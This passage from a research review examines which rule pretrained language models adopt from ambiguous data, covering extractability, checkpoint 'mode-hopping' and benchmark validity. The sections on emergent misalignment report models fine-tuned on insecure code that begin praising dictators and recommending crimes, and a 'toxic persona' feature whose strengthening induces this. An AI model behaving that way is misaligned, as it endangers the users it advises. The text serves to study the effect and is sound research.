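The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is the least controlled part of the comparison. Only one model was pretrained on 30 billion words, and its text also included news, web pages and stories, so the kind of text changed along with the amount. The 1-million-word models differed in size, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million. The trend between 10 million and 1 billion words doesn't have these problems, but all the models in that range still preferred surface features when there were no exceptions.

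Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining first teaches a model linguistic features and later teaches it which features matter. There may instead be only one process, in which further pretraining keeps making the linguistic feature easier to use until it is easier than the surface one. A control task can't rule this out, because it shows that a model can learn a feature from thousands of clear examples, but not how easily.

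### Measuring how easily a model can use a feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) developed a way to measure this ease. They wanted to explain why BERT, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, tends to rely on word overlap, for example by labeling "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". This is puzzling because a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's features with over 90% accuracy, and about 10% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap are counterexamples.

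Their explanation combines two quantities. *Extractability* is how easily a model can learn to detect a feature after pretraining. *Evidence* is the share of fine-tuning examples in which the spurious feature appears without the core one. The more extractable the core feature is relative to the spurious feature, the less evidence the model should need before it uses the core feature.

To measure extractability they used *minimum description length*, which Voita and Titov (2020) had introduced as a probing method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine that two people have the same sentences, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them using as few bits as possible:

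1. The sender transmits the first block of labels directly, at one bit each.
2. Both people train the same classifier on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block. If the classifier gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain the classifier on the larger set and repeat until the receiver has every label.

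The description length is the total number of bits. In the hypothetical example below, the classifiers for an easy and a hard feature end up equally good.

| Block | Labels | Easy feature: p | Bits | Hard feature: p | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Sent directly | 100 | Sent directly | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 | 9 |
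| Total | 1,000 | | 113 | | 312 |

Ordinary probe accuracy would be about the same for both features, but the hard one takes nearly three times as many bits. If the hard feature is the core one, its relative extractability is 113/312, or 0.36. A ratio above 1 would mean the core feature is easier to extract.

Description length doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, since nobody has to transmit the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this makes the measure well suited to fine-tuning, where a network's size is a poor guide to its effective complexity. Lovering and colleagues updated the whole network while measuring description length, so their measure reflects how fast fine-tuning learns a feature as well as what a frozen backbone contains.

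### How well extractability predicts the choice

Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on sequences of ten numbers, using a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The spurious feature was always whether the number 2 appeared. When the core feature was whether 1 appeared, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network learned the core rule without errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the spurious rule. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, it was much harder to extract, with a description length about a thousand times that of the spurious feature. The network failed to adopt this core rule even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious one.

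For the main test, they built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. The core feature was a grammar rule, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious features included sentence length, verb tense and whether particular words appeared. For each dataset, they found the smallest tested share of exceptions at which a fine-tuned model became nearly perfect (an F-score above 0.99). They then compared this share with the description lengths.

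The table gives rank correlations across the datasets. A value of −1 in the first column would mean that datasets with higher ratios always needed fewer exceptions. The GloVe model is a recurrent network that starts from pretrained word vectors.

| Model | Ratio of spurious to core length | Spurious length alone | Core length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
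| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The ratio is a good predictor for BERT and RoBERTa and a moderate one for GPT-2. But for RoBERTa, nearly all of its predictive power comes from the spurious feature's description length, so those results are weak evidence that the *core* feature's extractability matters. The GloVe result is also weak, because that model could learn only 11 of the 20 core features even without a competing spurious feature. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with a similar measure based on validation loss, the correlation for GloVe disappeared, while those for the other four models stayed between −0.56 and −0.81.

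When the training data had no exceptions, it was fully ambiguous because both the core feature and the spurious one fit every label. The fine-tuned models generally relied on the core feature in these cases if it was easier to extract than the spurious one. This agrees with the diagonal network, where a feature that pretraining used heavily is penalized less.

The prediction is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the predictor and the outcome are closely related. To measure the core feature's description length in English, Lovering and colleagues trained the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. The exceptions in the fine-tuning data teach the same distinction. The researchers note that they haven't shown that extractability *causes* a model to use a feature. Changing extractability with extra training before fine-tuning would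 be a better test.

Their English test also never includes the core feature on its own, so a model that learned "both features are present" would get the same perfect score as one that learned the core rule. MSGS avoids this problem because its test sentences include each feature without the other.

Extractability could still explain why RoBERTa needs much more pretraining to prefer linguistic features than to represent them. On many tasks in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, the part of the description length attributed to the probe began to fall once there was enough pretraining data, which suggests the features were becoming more accessible. But Warstadt and colleagues didn't measure description lengths, and Lovering and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining. Measuring description lengths on the MSGS tasks at different amounts of pretraining would show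 whether a model switches rules when the linguistic feature becomes the easier one to extract.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

Many language models go through a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response gets a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to increase that reward. A reward can be ambiguous in the same way as a label. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether extractability also matters in this kind of training.

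The experiments trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews. The continuation had to be positive if the prompt contained the core feature and negative if it didn't, and a separate sentiment classifier calculated the reward. In one task, the core feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature was an "A" at the start of the prompt. The training prompts began with "A film review:" or "Movie review:", so both features predicted which continuation would earn the reward.

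The table shows what share of training prompts had to contain only the spurious feature before the model earned high rewards on such prompts.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Extractability ratio | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
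| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The hypothesis predicts exactly this order, and Cruz and colleagues found similar results with a larger GPT-2 and with a reward based on toxicity. However, they used only six tasks, and they designed one feature, whether the number of spaces is even or odd, to be practically impossible to extract. They also excluded runs that earned low rewards on prompts with neither feature.

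Results were more mixed on prompts with only the core feature, a combination that never appeared in training. More evidence against the spurious feature helped on these prompts in the rating task, but not consistently in the others. Some models may have learned to write positively only when both features were present, a rule that the English test of Lovering and colleagues couldn't exclude. In the task with the hardest core feature, strong evidence against the dash also reduced the reward on prompts with both features, perhaps because the model had learned to always write negatively.

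### Reruns with larger models

The results for RoBERTa-base look less secure after a rerun in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the entries on six of the ambiguous MSGS tasks, along with RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens. ELC-BERT, which won two of the competition's tracks, was trained on 100 million words. The table gives linguistic bias scores.

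| Linguistic feature | Surface feature | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction | Contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 |
| Control construction | "The" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in "-ing" form | "The" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 |
| Adjective | Contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
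| Adjective | "The" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 |
| Average | | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 |

Llama 2 had far more pretraining than RoBERTa-base but still preferred the surface rule in four of the six tasks. RoBERTa-base also almost always followed the presence of "the" when it and the main verb's form indicated different labels. But in 2020, Warstadt and colleagues reported that this model preferred a verb's form over the presence of "the", and called this one of their most striking results for it.

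The averages aren't comparable with the 2020 results, because the six tasks leave out sentence length, the surface feature that models ignore most readily. The organisers also removed sentences with words that were rare in their small training corpus. That probably doesn't explain a score of −0.95, but differences between fine-tuning runs might. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023), which introduced ELC-BERT, reports that the model averaged −0.26 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The 0.10 in the table may therefore have been partly luck.

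(The main results table in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives positive MSGS scores for all three models, such as 0.26 for Llama 2. Those figures seem to include the control tasks, on which nearly every model does well, so they don't indicate a linguistic preference.)

Factors other than pretraining data also matter. For models pretrained on the same 100 million words, Charpentier and Samuel report an average of −0.66 for RoBERTa and −0.42 for LTG-BERT, the design on which they based ELC-BERT. ELC-BERT also went through its text more than 450 times, compared with 20 times for the RoBERTa model. The number of words in a model's pretraining text is therefore only a rough measure of how much pretraining it has had.

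MSGS scores for newer models are harder to find. The BabyLM Challenge dropped MSGS in its 2024 round, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024), and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) doesn't list it among the 2026 tasks.

### English and German sentence transformations

The evidence that pretraining changes the preferred rule is stronger for tasks where a model has to rewrite a sentence. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) trained models to turn statements into questions. In simple sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ for "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", where the question should start with "has" but moving the first auxiliary gives "hasn't". They also trained models to turn active sentences into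 passive ones, a task with a similar ambiguity about which noun to move, and ran both tasks in English and German.

All the models did well on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, transformers trained from scratch moved the correct word only 4% to 7% of the time. The pretrained models T5, mT5 and BART did so 87% to 100% of the time, and mBART 59% to 98%. The pretrained models were much larger, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the same architectures relied on word order when they were trained from random weights.

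In *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) then asked which aspects of pretraining matter. Adding layers helped much more than adding width. Models pretrained on speech addressed to children developed a preference for grammatical structure with about a tenth as much data as models pretrained on Wikipedia or web text. Simpler text may teach this preference with less data, so a billion words is not a general threshold.

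The task's training data can also matter. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that language models learned the grammatical rule when their training sentences included clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, and tended towards word-order rules when the sentences were simpler. When the data had intermediate complexity and variety, the outcome depended on the random seed.

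### Artificial sentences and hand-picked features

Warstadt and colleagues generated sentences such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes" from templates and a vocabulary of about 3,000 entries. This let them control both features, and the odd meanings shouldn't affect a rule about verbs. But natural text has many weaker, overlapping cues, and a model may use several at once. A test built around two rules can't identify any other rule the model uses.

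The overall result also depends on which features were tested. Warstadt and colleagues left out some linguistic features, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, because most of their models couldn't learn them even from unambiguous labels. With more tasks about sentence length and fewer about title case, the same models would have seemed to favor linguistic features more. Comparing models with different amounts of pretraining is more informative than looking at any model's average score, although models that failed some controls were compared on fewer tasks.

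As with the word and the expression in HappyFaces, the labels don't make either rule the correct one. Warstadt and colleagues favour linguistic rules because they are usually more helpful in language tasks, but such tasks require much more than finding the main verb. For example, deciding whether one sentence follows from another takes grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world. The researchers note that models like RoBERTa-base still rely on surface cues for this task.

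## Large language models at different points in pretraining

RoBERTa's preference for linguistic rules grew with the amount of pretraining, but Warstadt and colleagues compared amounts that differed by a factor of ten or more, so they would have missed a preference that appeared and then disappeared in between. Some developers of large language models now release *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at many points during pretraining, so researchers can study the stages in between. They mostly test these checkpoints with ambiguous prompts, because prompting takes much less compute than fine-tuning.

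### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Through *in-context learning*, a large language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The examples usually fit more than one rule. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rule two versions of GPT-3 follow. In one prompt, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. How the model labels a positive restaurant review shows which one it adopted.

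The base model and a version with extra training to follow instructions both strongly preferred sentiment to the other features. They differed when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When word overlap predicted the label equally well, the base model followed overlap on 69.5% of the disambiguating examples, and the instruction-trained version did so on 39.2%. When the competing feature was the type of text (government documents or fiction), the base model followed it on 87.9% and the instruction-trained version on 28.7%. Instruction training may explain the difference, but the two versions also had different pretraining data.

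Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models. Replacing half of the examples with disambiguating ones made the instruction-trained model follow the type of text 37.3 points more often. Renaming the labels from 0 and 1 to words for the two types of text increased this by 66.8 points. For word overlap, disambiguating examples added 12.7 points, while renaming the labels caused a slight decrease. A prompt therefore works differently from a training set. Si and colleagues suggest that the model may partly be recognising a task it already knows, which would explain why renaming the labels can have a larger effect than adding eight disambiguating examples.

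Later studies used larger models but mostly addressed narrower questions. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with examples that identify the rule, using models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples in both tasks, and the gap generally grew as the prompt contained more of them. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from shallow cues. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that models learned to use text length as a cue, in one dataset even when the classes differed by only three tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models were not clearly less prone to this.

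### Six tests

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, applied this kind of test throughout pretraining. One of their prompts works like this:

8 − 7 = 1

1 + 1 = 2

192 − 189 = 3

68 − 60 = ?

A model that does the sum answers 8. A model that adds one to the last answer says 4. Both rules fit all three examples, so the examples are completely ambiguous. (The actual test uses 32 examples, so the shallow answer is always 33.)

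This is one version of the Successive Answer test. The table lists all six tests, with the answer that each kind of rule gives.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive Answer | Problems whose answers happen to count upwards | The next number | The solution |
| Repetitive Answer | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that doesn't | 83 | 16 |
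| Truthy Answer | Obviously true and obviously false claims, then "Frogs are reptiles" | True | False |
| Flipped Answer | Reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a positive review | Positive | Negative |
| Intuitive Answer | No examples, only a trick question about the price of a bat and a ball | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop Persona | About 90 dull facts about Hitler, such as his dog's name, then a question about "your" doctor | An unrelated name | Hitler's doctor |

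The first three tests are the most relevant to ambiguous data because only their examples fit two rules. The swapped labels in the fourth contradict the familiar rule, so it tests whether the model follows evidence against a habit. The last two are about reasoning and connecting facts. Results on all six are relevant to how steadily a model generalises.

Wen and colleagues ran the tests on OLMo3 (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion and 70 billion). Both models have public pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints. Five of the tests compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, so that a badly formatted answer doesn't count as a mistake. The results are averages over four random choices of examples.

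### Sudden reversals

On the adding-one test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such reversals *mode-hopping* and found them in both model families. In the persona test, OLMo3-32B named Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

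Smaller models changed less because they often kept using the shallow rule. OLMo3-7B scored near 0% throughout pretraining when asked to count letters after seeing examples that all had the same answer. It also mostly gave the intuitive but wrong answer to two of the three trick questions.

It makes more sense to talk about a model's preference between two particular rules than about its "mode", because the results don't support the idea that the whole network switches from one way of working to another. Checkpoints that did well with swapped labels on one set of film reviews, SST-2, did only somewhat better on another, IMDB (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation was close to zero between sentiment tasks and topic tasks, and strong only between paraphrases of the same dataset. The larger models had higher correlations, so their checkpoints differ more consistently, but the narrower description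 still makes more sense for them.

### Explanations that Wen and colleagues tested

Ordinary evaluation noise is an unlikely cause, because accuracy on ten common datasets, including sentiment, maths problems and general knowledge, stayed stable across the same checkpoints. Undertraining is also unlikely, because the models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the usual rule for efficient training recommends for their size. The kind of data did not change either, since Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, when the text is in random order.

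Accuracy may also exaggerate a smooth change. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and the reversals remained. This only partly addresses the problem, because a modest shift can also produce a large change in that difference. If two answers share all the probability and the log-odds of the right one fall from +1 to −1, the difference falls from 0.46 to −0.46, and the model's answer goes from right to wrong. The test questions are also very similar, so one such shift could affect nearly all of them at once. Likewise, when the bird and background weights in the two-feature score are almost equal, a small change in either can reverse the answer on every mismatched picture. The log-odds would be a better measure of how much the network changed.

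Wen and colleagues also considered whether the weights were just fluctuating during optimisation. They trained a checkpoint for one more step, with various batch sizes and learning rates, and its answers hardly changed. This rules out a preference that flips from step to step, but the preference could still drift over the 20 billion tokens between two checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the curve made the swings smaller but did not remove them, so part of the change probably comes from fluctuations that cancel out when averaged.

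Finally, they tested whether simpler internal solutions generalise better, as research on simplicity bias might suggest. They used several measures of complexity, such as the number of dimensions that a layer's activations effectively occupy. Even when they picked the best layer for each measure, the average correlation with accuracy was only 0.35 to 0.56, and selecting the best layer in the same way gave 0.4 for random numbers. Some checkpoints that followed the intended rule had simple activations and others had complex ones.

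### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues think of mode-hopping as a capacity problem. A network of limited size can't keep every useful circuit at full strength, so circuits for general rules compete with shallow ones from early in pretraining. Which kind is stronger may depend on the text in each stretch of training.

One experiment tested whether the pretraining data influence which rule the model prefers. Pretraining continued from a single OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three different selections of the original text. Random text produced the usual swings on the adding-one test. Text from stretches of the original run that had favoured the shallow rule kept the model on that rule, and text from stretches that had favoured the sum kept it on the sum. This is good evidence that the data influence the preference, although it covers one test and a small amount of training. It doesn't show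 that limited capacity is the reason, because data could change which rule a network prefers even if the network had plenty of room for both.

The evidence from model size is mixed. After the same number of tokens, larger models followed the intended rule more often. But larger models also do more computation per token, and Wen and colleagues found no advantage for them at equal computation. If a small model can catch up by training on more text, a fixed limit on its capacity isn't the whole explanation. However, OLMo3-32B does about 4.6 times as much computation per token as OLMo3-7B, so if both were trained on similar amounts of text, the equal-computation comparison covers only about the first fifth of the larger model's pretraining. Its advantage could appear later.

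### Insecure code as ambiguous data

Fine-tuning results also depend on the checkpoint. One of Wen and colleagues' fine-tuning tests uses *emergent misalignment*, an effect that researchers discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

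The code examples are ambiguous because they fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act like someone who wants to do harm". A question such as what to do about an annoying husband separates the two rules, because only the broad one applies to it. The security-course version makes the broad rule a poor explanation, since a well-meaning teacher would write the same code.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on insecure code, then measured the change in the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The change crossed zero repeatedly across the series, with the same data making some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Results were also unstable in two other tests, in which a model had to name a Python function from its inputs and outputs or a city from its distances to other cities.

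The sign changes should be interpreted with some caution because the effect is often weak in models of this size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The same control at each OLMo3 checkpoint would show how much of the variation comes from the broad rule.

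Schreiber and Goldstein also found that broad misalignment appears late in fine-tuning. In the runs where it appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Models can evidently learn the narrow rule first, which is hard to explain if the broad one is always easier to learn.

### Why a pretrained model can learn the broad rule

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested. A leading explanation is that the model already learned to represent harmful characters during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen an existing feature. In the diagonal network's terms, the broad rule would have a low penalty.

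Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such features in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They also made another model broadly misaligned through reinforcement learning, using only a score that rewarded bad answers. A score contains much less information than a full written answer, so they argue that the model may have drawn on a representation it already had.

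Nadaf tested this more directly by finding the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after two different introductions, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. He used the differences in activations to extract a small set of directions for each of four subjects. The sets overlapped far more than random ones would (0.51 versus 0.0008, where 1 is identical). Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

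This intervention also eliminated bad advice on the training subject, perhaps because giving reckless advice is itself part of the character. If the intervention had removed only the broad rule, the model should still have learned to give that advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model without the broad feature would adopt the narrow rule. Nadaf's model had also been through instruction training, so he leaves open whether the structure came from pretraining.

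In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The question-and-answer format may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got broad misalignment from human answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, and the lowest-rated answers caused more of it than the highest-rated ones. Surface details such as answer length can also have large effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models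 almost at once, largely because of a difference in the length of the answers.

The most direct way to test the role of pretraining is to change it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining data showed the behaviour that later counted as misaligned, using small models in an artificial world. On a hard task, more such data made the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread further, and the ratio of this spread to the change on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. On an easy task, the ratio stayed around 0.3. Realistic changes to pretraining have been less effective so far. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained on different mixtures of text about AI all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and no mixture was consistently better.

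How far misalignment spreads also follows a regular pattern across different pretrained models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured unsafe answers on others. Let p_in and p_out be the rates on the trained subject and on a new one. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to one line,

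Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so weaker spread came with weaker learning of the original behaviour. Changing which layers could learn altered the slope. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. OLMo-3-7B was a partial exception to the common pattern. Its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models, which is another reason not to treat the OLMo3 checkpoints as typical.

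### Linear readability before fine-tuning

A useful theory should predict what a model will learn from ambiguous data before anyone fine-tunes it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a measurement that does this well for factual knowledge. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Take a relation the model already knows, such as which continent a place is on, and give each answer a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra".
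2. Fine-tune the model on some of the places, so that it learns that Paris has a crab and Tokyo a zebra. Nothing in the training text mentions continents.
3. Ask about places that were not in the training set, such as Munich.
4. Compare the accuracy with a linear probe's accuracy at reading the continent from the original model's activations.

The training facts are ambiguous because a model can fit them by memorising each place's animal separately or by learning one animal for each continent. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, so only its answers about the new places show which it did.

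Mehri and Schütze used 70 relations and 11 models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new subjects afterwards. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for that ability, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in web text.

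This probe used only the 16 directions in which the activations varied most, so it would have missed a feature that made up a tiny part of the representation. It therefore measured something closer to a feature's salience than to its mere presence. This is one likely reason the results don't conflict with the earlier evidence that a probe can find features a network doesn't use.

The probe also predicted some of the mistakes. Its three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the errors between subjects. Most errors remain unexplained, though, and the main result is a correlation, because Mehri and Schütze didn't test whether making a relation more linearly readable improves generalisation.

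Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did make that kind of change for a different measurement. They trained models to show a behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under one system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). The behaviour tended to stay more specific to that prompt, rather than becoming general, if the model's activations under the prompt had been further from its default ones before training. The average correlations were 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they first trained a model to respond to a prompt more as it would by default, behaviours it later learned under that prompt spread more widely.

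### More pretraining and the intended rule

Despite the reversals, more pretraining still favours the intended rule on average, and Wen and colleagues conclude that models follow that rule more often as they get larger and read more text. But the trend doesn't hold between every pair of checkpoints, since another 20 billion tokens took OLMo3-32B from 81% to 0%. The switch to linguistic rules at 30 billion words in the RoBERTa experiments is based on a single model, so it could likewise partly reflect when that model's pretraining happened to stop.

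Stopping pretraining later doesn't always produce a better model. Wen and colleagues compared an OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well on their tests, with one at 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After identical further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one. The comparison covers only a few hand-picked checkpoints from one model, but it suggests that the preferences these tests measure can matter well beyond toy prompts.

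The claim also assumes that the intended rule is the more general one. This is true when the intended rule is to do the sum and the alternative is to count upwards. With insecure code, the intended rule is usually the narrower one, because someone who fine-tunes a model on flawed code doesn't want it to recommend crimes. Wen and colleagues count broad misalignment as successful generalisation, which is correct in their sense of the term. If pretraining makes abstract features such as a harmful character easier to use, it will help with tasks like the sums and hurt with tasks like insecure code.

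Salience could explain both the long-term trend and the reversals if further pretraining usually strengthens general features but the balance between two nearly equal features keeps shifting. To test this, one could apply Mehri and Schütze's probe, which already works on OLMo-3-7B, to OLMo3-32B at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens, and fine-tune each checkpoint on the same relabelled facts. If salience is the cause, relations that become harder to detect with the probe from one checkpoint to the next should also generalise less well after fine-tuning.

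## Whether the benchmarks still measure anything with pretrained models

If pretraining can change which rule a network adopts, a benchmark score depends on the pretrained model as well as the method under test. Researchers mostly use benchmarks such as Waterbirds to compare methods. For those comparisons to be useful, a method that does well on one benchmark should also do well on similar ones.

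Methods that do well on one spurious-correlation benchmark often do poorly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects, plants and animals in different surroundings. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

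### Three requirements and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

1. Ordinary training must fail on some groups. They measure how much an ordinarily trained model's accuracy varies between groups.
2. Different methods must get different scores. They measure how much worst-group accuracy varies between methods.
3. Similar benchmarks must agree about the methods.

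For the third requirement they need a measure of similarity, which they call K:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a model with ordinary training, and M_RW is the same model trained with extra weight on small groups. Suppose the ordinary model gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.2, and the reweighted model gives it 0.8. K for that picture is log 4, or about 1.39. (The reported values are presumably averages per picture, since the total for hundreds of pictures would be much larger.)

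K changed as expected on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

They then correlated the methods' scores for each pair of benchmarks. If a benchmark meets the third requirement, it should agree less with other benchmarks as the difference in K grows. The last column of the table shows how steeply this agreement declines.

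| Benchmark | K | Variation between groups | Variation between methods | Decline in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements. MultiNLI fails the third, and ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, fails all three.

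The first two requirements are quite weak. Bell and colleagues built a control dataset of animals and plants from two continents, and it met both requirements even though its spurious feature (the continent) is practically impossible to detect. The top score for Waterbirds on the third requirement also needs some caution, because one of the other benchmarks was Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with streets and farms as backgrounds. The two have the same K and probably rank the methods similarly, which would make the decline look steeper.

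### How the base models were pretrained

K describes a dataset together with a model. Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for images and BERT for text. K hardly changed when they varied the learning rate and batch size or replaced reweighting with group DRO, but these checks didn't include a different backbone.

Pretraining may explain why ImageNetBG failed. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned from labels to classify such pictures and had little need for the backgrounds. The version used also has no background labels, so its groups are just the nine classes. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a network trained from scratch would perform.

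The conclusion about MultiNLI is also doubtful. Bell and colleagues point out that a K from BERT can't be compared with one from a ResNet. But their set contains only one other text benchmark, and a single comparison can't show a decline, so the figure for MultiNLI must rely on comparisons with image benchmarks, which they say are invalid.

K also can't distinguish a missing feature from an unused one. The table gives hypothetical probabilities for the correct label of a waterbird on land.

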